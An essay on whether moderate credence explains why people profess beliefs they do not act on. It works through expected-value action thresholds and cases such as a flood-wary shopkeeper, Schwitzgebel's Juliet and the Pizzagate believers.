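# Low-confidence belief as an explanation of inconsistent behaviour, and its limits

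## Professed beliefs that behaviour does not match

People often profess a belief and then behave as though it were false. Philosophers and psychologists study this under headings such as self-deception, weakness of will and belief in conspiracy theories, and they disagree about whether these people believe the claim at all. One proposal, the weak-belief explanation, is that they believe it with only moderate confidence, which is enough for them to say it but not to act on it when acting requires a sacrifice. Other proposals attribute the mismatch to an attitude that only resembles belief, to a firm belief that for some reason does not guide behaviour, or to insincerity. The same question arises for language models, which can state a probability and then act in a way that may not fit it.

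A churchgoer says that the unrepentant go to hell, but outside church he lives much like his unbelieving neighbours. A woman tells her friends that the Covid vaccine contains microchips that 5G networks will switch on, but she has never asked a laboratory to test a vial. A householder by a river says flooding is a serious danger to the street but owns no flood barrier.

The pattern is also common in real life. The philosopher Neil Levy points out in *Belief and the failure to act or infer* that millions of Americans claimed to believe the "Pizzagate" theory of child abuse at a Washington restaurant, but few of them did anything about it. People can also act with more commitment than their stated confidence would suggest. In *Two Concepts of Belief Strength*, Van Leeuwen (2022) quotes a member of the Vineyard, an American evangelical church, who told an anthropologist: "I don't believe it.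 But I'm sticking with it. That's my definition of faith."

People can sincerely believe one thing and do another, because what they do also depends on what they want. The standard example goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Alexander Bain, and Crane and Farkas (2022) take it up in *The Limits of the Doxastic*. A person may be strongly convinced that giving up stimulants would make them healthier and happier, but keep taking them because they want the immediate pleasure more. Crane and Farkas extend the point to prejudice. Someone who favours men when hiring may be sincerely convinced that women are just as able, but simply feel more comfortable around men.

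Another explanation is weakness of will, which philosophers call akrasia. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, describes Fred, who knows that rain is likely and that arriving wet would hurt his chances of a business deal, but leaves his umbrella at home against his better judgement. Fred fails to act on his judgement about what to do, though his view of the weather is sound.

The mismatch between belief and behaviour is most puzzling when a person's wishes and professed belief both favour an act that the person could do, yet for years the person does not do it. A churchgoer who professes to believe in hell, for example, presumably wants to avoid it.

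### Maps by which we steer

Much of the discussion starts from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's remark that a belief is "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". In *Believing in Shmeliefs* (2024), Levy draws two requirements from this metaphor. A map is useful only if it is updated to match the ground, so a belief should change when the evidence changes. A map is also meant for finding the way, so a belief should affect what people do whenever its content is relevant and they have it in mind.

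A professed belief can fail either requirement, and Levy calls both kinds of failure "recalcitrance cases". In the first kind, the person does not act on the belief in circumstances that seem to call for action, as with the river householder. In the second, the person does not give up or adjust the belief when faced with persuasive evidence against it. Levy's example is a man who insists that his wife is faithful despite compelling evidence that she is not, evidence he would find persuasive if someone described the same marriage to him without names. Inattention, lapses and mental overload explain many failures of both kinds, but Levy thinks something more systematic is responsible when the failures are regular and prolonged.

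The two kinds of mismatch can occur separately. A member of a sect might act on a prophecy by selling her house, yet ignore every sign that the prophecy has failed. It therefore matters which kind an explanation is meant to cover. The weak-belief explanation mainly accounts for failures to act.

Ramsey's metaphor of belief as a map we steer by also allows more mismatch between belief and behaviour than it may seem to. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, recalls the street directory that nearly every driver in Melbourne once kept in the car. It was excellent for driving but useless for hiking, because it showed almost nothing about the terrain. A sensible person changes maps with the task, and by analogy may take a claim for granted in one situation but not in another where more depends on it. Levy adds that a bad map is still a map. "Thirty paces from the big palm tree" represents a territory,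 however little it helps somebody standing on a beach full of palm trees. A person could therefore have a real belief but be unable to guide their behaviour by it.

### Credence, outright belief and expected value

The weak-belief explanation depends on a distinction between outright belief, which is simply believing a claim, and credence, which is a degree of confidence in it from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Weatherson, following the philosopher Julia Staffel, says the two differ in how people reason with them. Someone who relies on an outright belief takes the claim as given and rules out the possibility that it is false, while someone who reasons with a credence, even a high one, still considers that possibility.

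His example involves two baseball fans, Sully and Mack, who can each choose one of two free bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win the World Series this year. Bet B pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004, which was in fact the Red Sox. Sully takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004, sees that B can't do worse than A, and takes B. Mack wonders whether it was 2005, decides that 2004 is very likely, and takes B too. They make the same choice from different states of mind, and their choices would differ only if Mack were much less sure. If his credence that it was 2004 were 0.7, a Red Sox victory this year would be worth 0.7 × $60 = $42 to him on bet B, against $50 on bet A (ignoring the slim chance that some other team won in 2004 and wins again). He ought then to switch to A, while Sully would stay with B.

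That is a simple expected value calculation. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence in that outcome. Suppose a flood would do £10,000 of damage to the householder's property, and a barrier that would keep out all the water costs £1,500. If her credence that a flood will come during the barrier's lifetime is 0.1, going without the barrier has an expected value of 0.1 × −£10,000 = −£1,000. Buying it has an expected value of −£1,500, because she pays that amount whether or not a flood comes, so she does better to go without. If her credence were 0.3, going without would have an expected value of −£3,000, and she should buy the barrier.

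At 0.1, her conduct may be consistent. One chance in ten of losing £10,000 is a serious danger by most people's standards, so what she tells the neighbours is true. Keeping her £1,500 is also the right decision, provided that she cares only about money here and has no special aversion to risk.

Philosophers disagree about how confident a person must be to count as believing something. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that people can believe a claim, in the everyday sense, while having relatively little confidence in it. Weatherson explains their thought with a television panellist who says "I think Tranmere will win" about a football league with many teams. The remark can be proper if Tranmere is merely the most likely winner, even though in a large enough league its chance of winning may be very small. Weatherson reserves "belief" for the stronger state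 of taking something as given, and regards the everyday word as a separate topic. The everyday word matters for the puzzle about behaviour because people use it to profess their beliefs. If "I believe" is as weak as Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre say, a person with a credence of 0.3 may sometimes use it without misreporting anything.

In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen introduces "religious credence" as the name of a separate attitude, closer in several respects to imagining than to ordinary belief. The term does not refer to a degree of confidence. His later paper uses "epistemic confidence" for how close to knowledge a belief feels, and links that to the "degrees of belief" of decision theory. He contrasts it with identity centrality, which is how far a person experiences a belief as part of his or her social identity. His example is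 Johan, a young Afrikaner who tells everyone he meets that his late father opposed apartheid. The story is central to who Johan is, but privately he is not sure it is true. He is sure that Istanbul used to be called Constantinople, but hardly cares about it. Van Leeuwen concludes that either confidence or identity can lead a person to tick "strongly agree" on a questionnaire, so the answer alone does not show how confident the person is.

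### Four explanations

There are four main possible explanations for why someone professes a belief but does not act on it. Here is how each applies to the woman with the microchip theory.

- Moderate credence. She gives the theory a credence of, say, 0.2. That is far higher than most people's, and high enough for her to bring it up with friends, but too low to make a laboratory test worth the money.
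- A non-belief attitude. Her state is not a belief of any strength. She is imagining the plot, or showing which side she is on, and she reports this as belief, perhaps because she mistakes it for belief herself. Van Leeuwen's religious credence is an attitude of this general sort.
- Firm belief that does not reach action. She is convinced, but her idea of the plot is so sketchy, or so dependent on what other people tell her, that she does not see what follows from it for her own conduct.
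- Insincere report. She does not believe the theory and knows that she does not; she says it to back her side or for fun.

Each of these four explanations could be right about a different person, even if all four people gave a pollster the same answer.

Moderate credence is an attractive explanation because it requires no new kind of mental state. People already weigh uncertain claims when they buy insurance or decide whether to take an umbrella, and the explanation applies the same capacity to creeds and conspiracy theories. That is a reason to prefer it if it fits the behaviour as well as its rivals do. But firm belief and insincerity are familiar too, as Levy argues in their favour, and so is imagining. The advantage is therefore largest over theories that posit a distinctive attitude, such as religious credence. Evidence that "belief" covers more than one attitude would outweigh this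 advantage. Van Leeuwen compares the word with "jade", which seemed to name one stone until chemists found that it covered two.

Moderate credence still leaves a good deal to explain. Even a small credence in hell implies a large expected loss, because the loss would be enormous, so low confidence does not easily explain the churchgoer's behaviour. People also state their beliefs flatly, without saying "I believe", and sometimes say they are certain. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre hold that belief requires little confidence but that assertion requires something much closer to full confidence. Their account of the everyday word "believe" therefore does not excuse a flat assertion made at a credence of 0.2.

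Low confidence also has trouble explaining why behaviour changes from one day to the next. Levy describes research by Deepak Malhotra, who found that Christians were more likely to bid in a charity auction on Sundays than on other days. Someone with a credence of 0.6 on Sunday should have about the same credence on Tuesday, so confidence alone cannot explain the difference. Something else must vary, and the obvious candidate is how much the person is thinking about religion.

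Levy's other kind of mismatch, the failure to respond to evidence, seems harder to explain by moderate credence than by firm belief. Suppose a piece of evidence is four times as likely to turn up if a claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, it should lower a credence of 0.3 to about 0.1, but a credence of 0.99 only to about 0.96. People with moderate credence should therefore be easy to persuade. If repeated rebuttals don't change a half-believer's credence, low confidence does not explain why, though distrust of the people rebutting the claim might.

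Finally, a defender of the explanation needs a way to find out a person's credence. *The next swan*, an online essay on Ramsey, stresses that he took degree of belief to measure what a person would do, not the intensity of a feeling. This makes it easy to argue in a circle. Anyone who infers from the missing flood barrier that the householder's credence is 0.1, and then cites the 0.1 to explain why the barrier is missing, has explained nothing. The figure has to come from other evidence, such as a bet she would accept or her decisions about insurance.

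## How a moderate degree of belief produces mixed behaviour

A shopkeeper says the river will flood this weekend. She moves her car to a paid car park up the hill but leaves all her stock in the shop. A steady credence of 0.3 that the river will flood makes sense of both decisions. Her neighbours, however, think she is being inconsistent. They reason that if she believes the river will flood, she should clear the shop, and if she doesn't, she has wasted her money on the car park.

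### The action threshold

Suppose that an action costs C whether or not some claim is true, and that it prevents a loss of L if the claim is true. Assume too that the action is certain to work (one that might fail takes more confidence to justify). Let p be the person's credence in the claim. The expected value of acting is −C, and the expected value of doing nothing is −pL. Acting is therefore the better choice when pL is greater than C, which is the same as

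p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold, the credence at which the action starts to be worth its cost. For the car, the cost is £10 and the possible loss is £1,000, so the threshold is 0.01. Clearing the shop would cost £4,000 in removal vans and lost trade and would save £10,000 of stock, so the threshold is 0.4. At a credence of 0.3, leaving the car by the river has an expected loss of £300, far more than the £10 for parking. Leaving the stock has an expected loss of £3,000, less than the £4,000 cost of moving it.

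The table adds a third precaution, emptying a cellar of old goods, and a second shopkeeper whose credence is 0.6.

| Action | Cost | Loss prevented | Threshold | Worth it at 0.3? | Worth it at 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the car | £10 | £1,000 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Clear the shop | £4,000 | £10,000 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Empty the cellar | £700 | £1,000 | 0.7 | No | No |

Each action has its own threshold of credence, so anyone whose credence lies between two thresholds will take only the action with the lower one. The neighbours miss this because they look for a single point at which she becomes a believer and does everything a believer would do.

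This explanation can be tested. A person with one steady credence should take every precaution whose C/L is below some cut-off and none above it. A shopkeeper who emptied the cellar but left the car by the river would break this pattern, because the first decision needs a credence above 0.7 and the second a credence below 0.01. The pattern gives only a rough estimate of the credence, though. Moving the car and leaving the stock only shows that her credence is between 0.01 and 0.4, and someone who thought a flood very unlikely, at 0.05, would have done the same.

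The formula also covers actions that rely on a claim instead of guarding against a danger. If an action gains G when the claim is true and loses X when it is false, it is worth taking when p > X/(X + G). (For the car, X is £10 and G is £990, so the threshold is again 0.01.) Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, gives an example in which the threshold can become extreme. Coraline has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415. She is offered a bet that pays $1 if the book is right and costs her a fixed sum if it is wrong. If the sum is $10, she needs a credence of about 0.91, and she would bet. If it is a billion dollars, she needs a credence within about a billionth of 1, and she would refuse, since neither books nor memory are that reliable. So even a person who is nearly certain can show mixed behaviour when the odds are long enough. Moderate credence explains mixed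 behaviour in more everyday decisions, where a precaution costs a tenth or a half of what it might save.

In Weatherson's story, the sum at stake in Coraline's bet about Agincourt is written on a slip of paper in an envelope. She has somehow convinced herself that the sum is 10, though she saw a few minutes ago that it is a billion, and she takes the bet. An observer who inferred her credence from this choice, assuming that she knew the stakes, would conclude that she was absurdly sure about Agincourt. Weatherson finds the source of the mistake by changing one part of the situation at a time. Coraline takes $50 when offered either that or the sum in the envelope, but she chooses sensibly when a bet about Agincourt doesn't involve the envelope. Her strange choices therefore come from her false belief about the sum, not from her confidence about the battle.

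Weatherson takes an imperfect reasoner to have a credence of, say, 0.6 when they mostly behave as a perfectly rational person with that credence would, and other features of their mind explain most of the exceptions. For example, a shopkeeper who leaves her car by the river might have forgotten where she parked it.

### Saying "I believe it" at a credence of 0.3

Talking is also an action, and it usually carries little risk. If the shopkeeper warns a neighbour about a flood, she risks slight embarrassment but may save the neighbour's car. So she can have good reason to say "I believe it's going to flood" even at quite a low credence, though that doesn't settle whether she does believe it.

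Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre base their view that belief is weak on which sentences sound right. "It's raining but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds wrong, while "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds fine, which suggests that believing requires less than being sure. They also say that if a lottery ticket has a one in a hundred chance of winning, it seems odd to assert flatly that it will lose but reasonable to believe that it will.

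A third argument is based on what linguists call neg-raising. People usually hear "I don't think she's coming" as "I think she's not coming", as if the "not" had moved from one verb to the other. "Want" works the same way, but stronger expressions such as "need" and "is certain that" don't. If only verbs for weak attitudes allow this, "think" and "believe" probably express weak attitudes too.

Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that people often say "I believe" to hedge a claim rather than to report a belief, and that such a statement could be literally false but still appropriate. Clarke compares this to a remark attributed to the American congressman Thaddeus Stevens. When Abraham Lincoln asked whether Senator Simon Cameron would steal, Stevens supposedly answered that Cameron would not steal a red-hot stove. Stevens meant that Cameron would steal anything else, and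 the remark made that point even if Cameron would in fact have stolen the stove too. Similarly, "I believe it will flood" may be acceptable because it conveys qualified support for the claim, even if the speaker does not strictly believe it.

Clarke thinks people feel torn about whether to believe that a lottery ticket will lose, so the example doesn't favour either side. Clarke also points to other everyday English expressions for attributing belief that fail the tests for weakness. Even if "believe" and "think" are weak verbs, ordinary speakers may still have a concept of strong belief.

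The shopkeeper can truly report a belief with limited confidence if Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre are right, or hedge without having a belief if Clarke is right. A third proposal fits her case less well. In *Believe is Strong but Subjective*, Koev, Bill and Mohammadi discuss Koev's earlier suggestion that "believe" conveys high certainty but marks it as subjective or short of evidence. On that reading, someone who says "I believe" is telling us that they are confident on grounds they don't expect others to share, so we can't infer a moderate credence from their choice of words.

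The figure of 0.3 is also a problem, because *Belief is weak* holds that believing something requires thinking it likely, or at least likelier than the alternatives. The panellist who backed Tranmere had many teams to choose from, but the shopkeeper's question has only two answers, flood or no flood. At 0.3, she thinks "no flood" is more than twice as likely as "flood", so by this standard she believes that the river won't flood. She could truly say that she believes in the flood if the question had more answers. If someone asked what would close the street this winter, for example, a flood at 0.3 might be likelier than roadworks, a burst main or nothing at all.

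Listeners also seem to take "believe" to mean more than 0.3. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several older studies of the probabilities that people attach to hedges, and gives 0.67 for "believe", 0.63 for "I think it's" and 0.49 for "think" alone. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) uses survey figures in which the median for "we believe" is 75%, slightly above the 70% for "likely". The plural may inflate that figure. Clarke notes that "we believe" doesn't seem to work as a hedge in the way that "I believe" does. These are averages for how people interpret the words, and an individual speaker may mean something weaker. Still, a neighbour who hears "I believe it's going to flood" will probably assume that the shopkeeper's credence is about twice what it is.

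This limits how much inaction moderate credence can explain. Suppose that a person who sincerely says "I believe it" about a yes-or-no question has a credence of at least 0.5. Low confidence can then justify skipping a precaution only if the precaution costs at least half of what it would save. If "believe" requires a credence of at least 0.67, the precaution must cost at least two thirds of what it would save. The shopkeeper with a credence of 0.6 fits this account, since she clears the shop and leaves only the cellar. Her colleague with a credence of 0.3 also behaves sensibly, but we have to take her words loosely, as a hedge or a warning. If someone firmly professes a belief but won't take even a precaution that costs little compared with what it would save, their behaviour needs a different explanation.

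### Belief as planning, and belief as a high threshold

Weatherson objects that such a weak state can't play the role that philosophers of action give to belief. They generally accept some version of the principle that if you intend to do A, believe that doing B is the only way to do A, and have thought clearly about it, then something has gone wrong if you don't intend to do B. Suppose a football fan intends to be in the champions' home town on the night they win the league. Her best guess is that Tranmere will win, though she gives them only a one in ten chance. If that guess counts as a belief, she believes that the only way to carry out her plan is to be in Tranmere's home town that night. By the principle, she is then incoherent if she doesn't book a room there, but not booking one is obviously sensible. So either the principle is wrong or her guess is not the kind of belief it covers,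 and Weatherson accepts the second conclusion.

Both sides could be right, because Weatherson is not trying to describe the everyday word "believe". A person may believe something in the weak, everyday sense without being willing to plan on the assumption that it is true. This helps the weak-belief explanation of the shopkeeper, who wants to save her stock and says she believes the flood is coming, but leaves the stock where it is. She isn't incoherent, because she never treated the flood as settled.

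Many philosophers instead identify belief with credence above a fixed threshold, a position called Lockeanism. If the threshold is 0.95, both shopkeepers fall well short of believing in the flood, and they are wrong about themselves or speaking loosely when they say they believe in it. A believer would take every precaution that cost less than 95% of the loss it prevented, so her behaviour would hardly look mixed. A high threshold therefore undermines the idea that people who act inconsistently do believe what they profess, but only weakly.

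High thresholds also have problems, and Weatherson sets out several. There is no important difference between a credence of 0.9876 and one of 0.9875, but a threshold of 0.98755 would make only the first a belief. Thresholds also cause trouble when people combine beliefs. If someone has a credence of 0.96 in each of two independent claims, her credence in both together is about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.95, she believes each claim but doesn't believe that both are true.

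Weatherson also imagines a scientist, Marie, who knows that an event has a 0.999 chance of happening and tells her assistant that it probably will, though it might not. The event doesn't happen. A false belief is a mistake, but Marie made no mistake, so her very high credence can't have been a belief.

Lowering the threshold for belief does not solve the problem of combining beliefs. If two independent claims each have a credence of 0.6, the credence that both are true is only 0.36, so anyone who defines belief as thinking a claim more likely than not will face the problem more often. The action threshold avoids it because the calculation uses only credences, costs and losses. We can work out whether the shopkeeper should move her car without first deciding whether she believes there will be a flood.

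### When the credence itself changes

A steady credence can't explain why the Christians were more likely to bid in a charity auction on Sundays. One response, which philosophers call the shifting view, is that a person's credence changes with the situation. Much of the argument about this view concerns a single imaginary case.

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling and has often defended it with complete sincerity. But when she looks around a new class, some students strike her as brighter than others, and the black students never do. An excellent essay surprises her more if a black student wrote it, and her bias affects her grading. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that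 a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and try hard to correct it.

A steady, moderate credence doesn't explain Juliet's behaviour well. If her credence in racial equality were 0.6, we would expect some hesitation when she argues for it, but she has none. Much of her bias also shows up in reactions she doesn't choose, such as surprise. The action threshold determines when a choice is worth making, so it doesn't apply to these reactions.

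Schwitzgebel himself says that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are intellectually equal. He treats belief as a cluster of dispositions, or tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways. In an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so, skate warily, warn other skaters and shudder at the thought of falling through. Juliet has some of the dispositions that go with believing in equality and lacks others.

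Schwitzgebel compares Juliet to a computer that is nearly always stable but tends to crash after a print job. Calling the computer stable is fine if you only want it for games, but misleading if you want to print a dissertation. Similarly, saying that Juliet believes in equality is fine if you want to know which side she will take in a debate, but it would mislead a black student who is deciding whether to take her class.

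He also thinks that a single number for degree of belief is often inadequate, because dispositions can vary in several ways at once. A credence of 0.5 might describe someone who is hesitant both in debate and in the classroom, but not Juliet, who is fully committed in debate and biased in the classroom.

Schwitzgebel has two objections to the shifting view. First, it can't describe Juliet's overall attitude. People don't stop having beliefs when they think about something else, so there should be an answer to whether she believes in equality while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. Second, she can show both sides at once. While grading a black student's essay on intellectual equality, she might agree with its conclusion but undervalue the essay. A credence that shifts between high and low can't be both at the same time.

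Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, answers the first objection by saying that credences needn't change whenever someone switches activity. Juliet may have one steady credence while she mows the lawn, washes up and sleeps, and a different one only when something triggers it, such as meeting a black student. This seems right, and it settles what her credence is while she mows the lawn. Rowbottom suggests that by what somebody believes in general, we usually mean what they believe when calm. For Juliet, that would be a high credence in equality.

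But Juliet's credence when she is calm doesn't help a student choosing a class, who needs to know what happens once Juliet has seen them. A full description would have to list her credence in each kind of situation. This is fairly close to what Schwitzgebel recommends, except that he would list dispositions instead of Rowbottom's numbers.

Rowbottom's replies to the second objection are weaker. One is that people can be wrong about their own credences. Juliet may sincerely judge that the races are equal while her actual credence is low enough to explain how she grades the essay. That is possible, but then her credence hasn't shifted at that moment; it is low and she doesn't know it. The reply is also awkward for anyone who hopes to learn people's credences by asking them.

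Rowbottom also replies that Juliet's credence may fluctuate too fast for anyone to notice. He points out that even physicists can't measure velocity at an instant and have to average it over a short interval. But he concedes that it would be extremely difficult to distinguish rapid shifts in credence from an odd set of dispositions. If no observation could distinguish them, Juliet's grading gives us no reason to prefer his description to Schwitzgebel's.

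Finally, he replies that even if some people have both reactions at once, the shifting view could still be true of those who have them at different times. He claims only that shifting is a serious possibility in cases like Juliet's, and he expects different explanations to be right for different people.

### Two ways for a credence to shift

Rowbottom describes two mechanisms. In the first, new information changes the person's credence. For example, Jack tells his wife that he doesn't expect rain on tomorrow's hike, then hears a new forecast in the morning and packs his waterproofs. Nobody finds this puzzling. The change is harder to spot when the person was only just confident enough to make the original claim. Suppose a priest in a crisis of doubt says that God exists and then hears about a natural disaster. A small piece of evidence can lower his confidence below the level needed to make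 that claim, and observers who didn't know how close he was to that level will be baffled by his behaviour.

The same mechanism can work irrationally. Kaipeng, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, is a convert to Stoicism who sincerely argues that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. Rowbottom supposes that Kaipeng's credence that death is bad is 0.1 on the assumption that his own death is not imminent and 0.9 on the assumption that it is. In his barracks, his credence is 0.1. On the battlefield, he realises that he may be about to die, his credence rises to 0.9, and he trembles. The nearness of death is hardly evidence that death is bad, and Rowbottom accepts that Kaipeng is not ideally rational. But the explanation requires only that Kaipeng's credence shifts, whether or not the shift is reasonable.

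The second mechanism is mood. Antonio, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, feels certain at the birth of a child that God is involved, but finds the idea foolish when the church gossips have invaded his house. His information about God's existence may be the same on both occasions. Rowbottom suggests that Antonio's credence is highest when he feels wonder, lower when he is calm and lowest when he is irritated.

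A shift of either kind changes which actions are sensible only if it moves the credence across an action's threshold. Suppose the sound of heavy rain frightens the shopkeeper and raises her credence from 0.3 to 0.5. She should now clear the shop, because the threshold for doing so is 0.4. She should not change what she does about the car or the cellar, whose thresholds are 0.01 and 0.7. If fear made her empty the cellar too, the rise to 0.5 would not explain it.

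Crane and Farkas think that Juliet's behaviour, like the biased hiring they describe, may come from her preferences rather than her beliefs. She might invite only white students to special meetings after class because she finds them more appealing. This explains the meetings well, but it is a weaker explanation of why Schwitzgebel's Juliet underestimates how clever particular people are. Liking someone less doesn't in itself make their essay look less intelligent, though it could make her read it less charitably.

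### What would count against shifting

The shifting view could easily be used to explain any behaviour. If Juliet treats a student fairly, a defender of the view can say that her credence in equality was high at that moment, and if she doesn't, that it had dropped. Changing the stakes makes this even easier. If the stock in the shop were worth £100,000 and still cost £4,000 to move, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, and a shopkeeper with a credence of 0.3 should now clear the shop. If she doesn't, the defender could say that the thought of such a loss pushed her credence below 0.04. If the stock were worth even more, the defender could say that her credence fell further.

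Ramsey's account of degrees of belief rules out this last move. In a passage Rowbottom quotes, Ramsey says that having a definite degree of belief implies a willingness to bet at the same odds whatever the stake. The size of the loss already enters the calculation as L. If it also changes p, the theorist has counted it twice and can no longer predict what the person will do. This is a problem for part of Rowbottom's case, since he first introduces Kaipeng as someone whose credence may change because the penalty for being wrong has become clear. People's confidence may respond to stakes, but anyone who says so needs evidence besides the behaviour they want to explain.

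Another possibility is the change of map that Weatherson describes. His character Erwin says without hesitation that Agincourt was six centuries ago, but he refuses a bet that would do a little good if the battle was in 1415 and send everyone to "The Bad Place" if it wasn't. His credence need not have changed. He has only stopped treating the date as settled and started treating it as very probable. In normal people, Weatherson says, such changes are predictable, easy to reverse and free of emotion. If fear or irritation causes the change, as with Kaipeng and Antonio, we would expect the person to feel some emotion. These signs could help to distinguish a change in credence from a change in what a person is willing to take for granted.

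A change in credence should affect more than one piece of behaviour. Rowbottom stresses that shifts usually affect many beliefs together. Someone who learned that an asteroid was about to hit the Earth, for example, would think differently about school, work and smoking. So if seeing a black student lowers Juliet's credence in equality, then while the student is in front of her she should also offer worse odds on the claim and become less sure of other things that depend on it. If her grading changes but her odds stay the same, her credence has not shifted, and the cause must be something else, such as her feelings or her judgement of that particular student.

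The defender also has to name the trigger in advance. Someone could check next term whether her credence drops when she meets a new class, but not whether it drops whenever she acts in a biased way. Schwitzgebel makes a similar demand of people who excuse a believer's failure to act. Ryle's skater may fail to warn the others because the sun is in his eyes, or because he would enjoy seeing them fall in, and in neither case does his silence count against his believing that the ice is thin. But if we allowed an excuse for every failure, we could credit anybody with any belief, so Schwitzgebel would reject excuses that make the general claim useless.

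His own account has to be made specific in the same way. Almost any mixture of behaviour could count as in-between belief, and we can't predict from the label what Juliet will do next. The label is informative only if we list which of her dispositions fit the belief and which don't.

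## Why high stakes strain the explanation

The thresholds for the shopkeeper's car, stock and cellar apply only if each precaution is certain to work, and few are. If the removal vans have only an 80% chance of reaching the shop before the water does, she needs to be surer of the flood to justify paying for them.

The chance that an action would achieve its aim if the claim were true is its efficacy, e. Acting costs C and still leaves a chance of p(1 − e) that the loss happens anyway, so its expected value is −C − p(1 − e)L. The expected value of doing nothing is −pL, as before. Acting is the better choice when peL is greater than C, so the condition for acting becomes

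p > C/(eL).

For clearing the shop, this raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

If a person weighs expected value and doesn't act, the formula also implies that her credence is at most C/(eL). C, e and L must be her own estimates, and L must reflect how much she minds the loss, not how much other people think she should. The table gives this limit when the loss is 1,000 times the cost of acting.

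| Efficacy | Threshold | Credence of someone who doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | Could be anything |

At an efficacy of 0.1, someone who does nothing gives the claim less than one chance in a hundred. She is nearly sure that the claim is false, so it would be odd to call that weak belief. At an efficacy of 0.0001, the threshold is 10, which no credence can reach. Even someone certain of the claim would do nothing, so we learn nothing about her confidence from her inaction.

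Moderate credence therefore explains inaction only in a middle range. The woman who gives the microchip theory a credence of 0.2 should take an action if it would be worth more than five times its cost supposing the theory is true. If it would be worth less than its cost even then, she shouldn't take it, however confident she is. Her low confidence makes a difference only when eL is between one and five times C. For someone with a credence of 0.5, the range is only from one to two times C, so doubling the loss can take her out of it.

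The confidence threshold for acting also depends on whose losses the person counts. In an interview with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host Rob Wiblin summarises an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan argues that voters lose little by holding foolish beliefs about policy, because a single vote has almost no chance of changing an election. Suppose a voter thinks that a policy may cost each of 60 million citizens £1,000. Her vote has a one in ten million chance of stopping it, and finding out how to vote would take an evening that she values at £20. If she cares only about her own £1,000, the threshold is 200,000, so she should stay at home however sure she is. If she cares equally about everyone's £1,000, the threshold is about 0.003. Staying at home is therefore compatible with certainty if she is selfish, but only with near disbelief if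 she is perfectly altruistic.

### Pizzagate

The Pizzagate theory spread during the 2016 American presidential election, after hackers got into the email of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. According to The Conversation's *Conspiracy theories are dangerous even if they don't affect behaviour* (2022), rumours on right-wing platforms linked Clinton to a child sex-trafficking ring in the basement of Comet Ping Pong, a Washington pizzeria. On 4 December 2016, Edgar Maddison Welch, who had driven from North Carolina, walked into the restaurant with an assault rifle, a revolver and a shotgun. Mercier writes in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that Welch wanted to make sure nobody was holding children hostage in the basement, but the restaurant had no basement. Welch, who fired his gun but injured no one according to a Smith College account, went to prison.

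Levy (2025), in *Betting on Scams*, counts only two or three people willing to act on the theory, out of the millions who said they believed it. Mercier takes this kind of inaction as evidence that most of the others held the theory as what he calls a reflective belief, which has little influence on behaviour, unlike the intuitive beliefs people get from seeing things for themselves.

One of his examples, which The Conversation describes, is an online review of the restaurant. The reviewer complained about the pizza, endorsed the theory and mentioned having taken their children there. Eating somewhere else takes almost no effort and very reliably keeps your children out of a particular basement, so the threshold for doing so is close to zero. Even a credence of 0.01 should have sent the family to another restaurant. But the example works only if the reviewer had already heard the theory when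 they took their children there. Someone who first heard it after the meal, or who had never been there and wanted to damage the business, could have written the same review.

Levy repeats another of Mercier's examples. In Orléans in 1969, a rumour spread that Jewish shopkeepers were kidnapping girls. At its height, fervent believers stopped outside the shops and stared. Staring had almost no chance of freeing a kidnapped girl, so no credence in the rumour, high or low, makes sense of it as a rescue attempt. Levy thinks the staring expressed a general hostility to Jews.

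Mercier does not conclude that these people lack confidence. He tells 80,000 Hours that reflective beliefs can be as strong as intuitive ones, so the difference is "not just a matter of confidence". He points out that an employee who has seen the boss shredding documents will probably be too frightened to talk. People who say the CIA organised the 11 September 2001 attacks don't seem frightened.

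The idea that people can profess a belief at little risk is harder to defend when the belief itself implies that professing it is dangerous. Suppose that someone gets £10 worth of satisfaction from publicly accusing the CIA, values his life at £1 million, and thinks that a guilty CIA would have a one in a thousand chance of killing him for it. Speaking out is then worthwhile only if his credence in its guilt is below 0.01. At 0.3, he should keep quiet. He could reply that even a murderous agency would ignore someone as unimportant as he is, and if the chance of retaliation were one in a million, he could speak freely at any credence. But then his low estimate of the danger, rather than his moderate credence, explains why he speaks.

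A common reply to the argument from inaction is that rescuing the children would have been dangerous and that most believers lived far away. Levy finds this reply in Joseph Sommer's *In the Mind or in the World* (2026), which explains much of the apparent difference between kinds of belief by how far away the evidence is. Danger and distance both raise C in the formula, and could easily raise it enough to excuse people from an armed raid. If someone values freeing the children at 20 times C, and a raid has a one in ten chance of succeeding, the threshold is 0.5.

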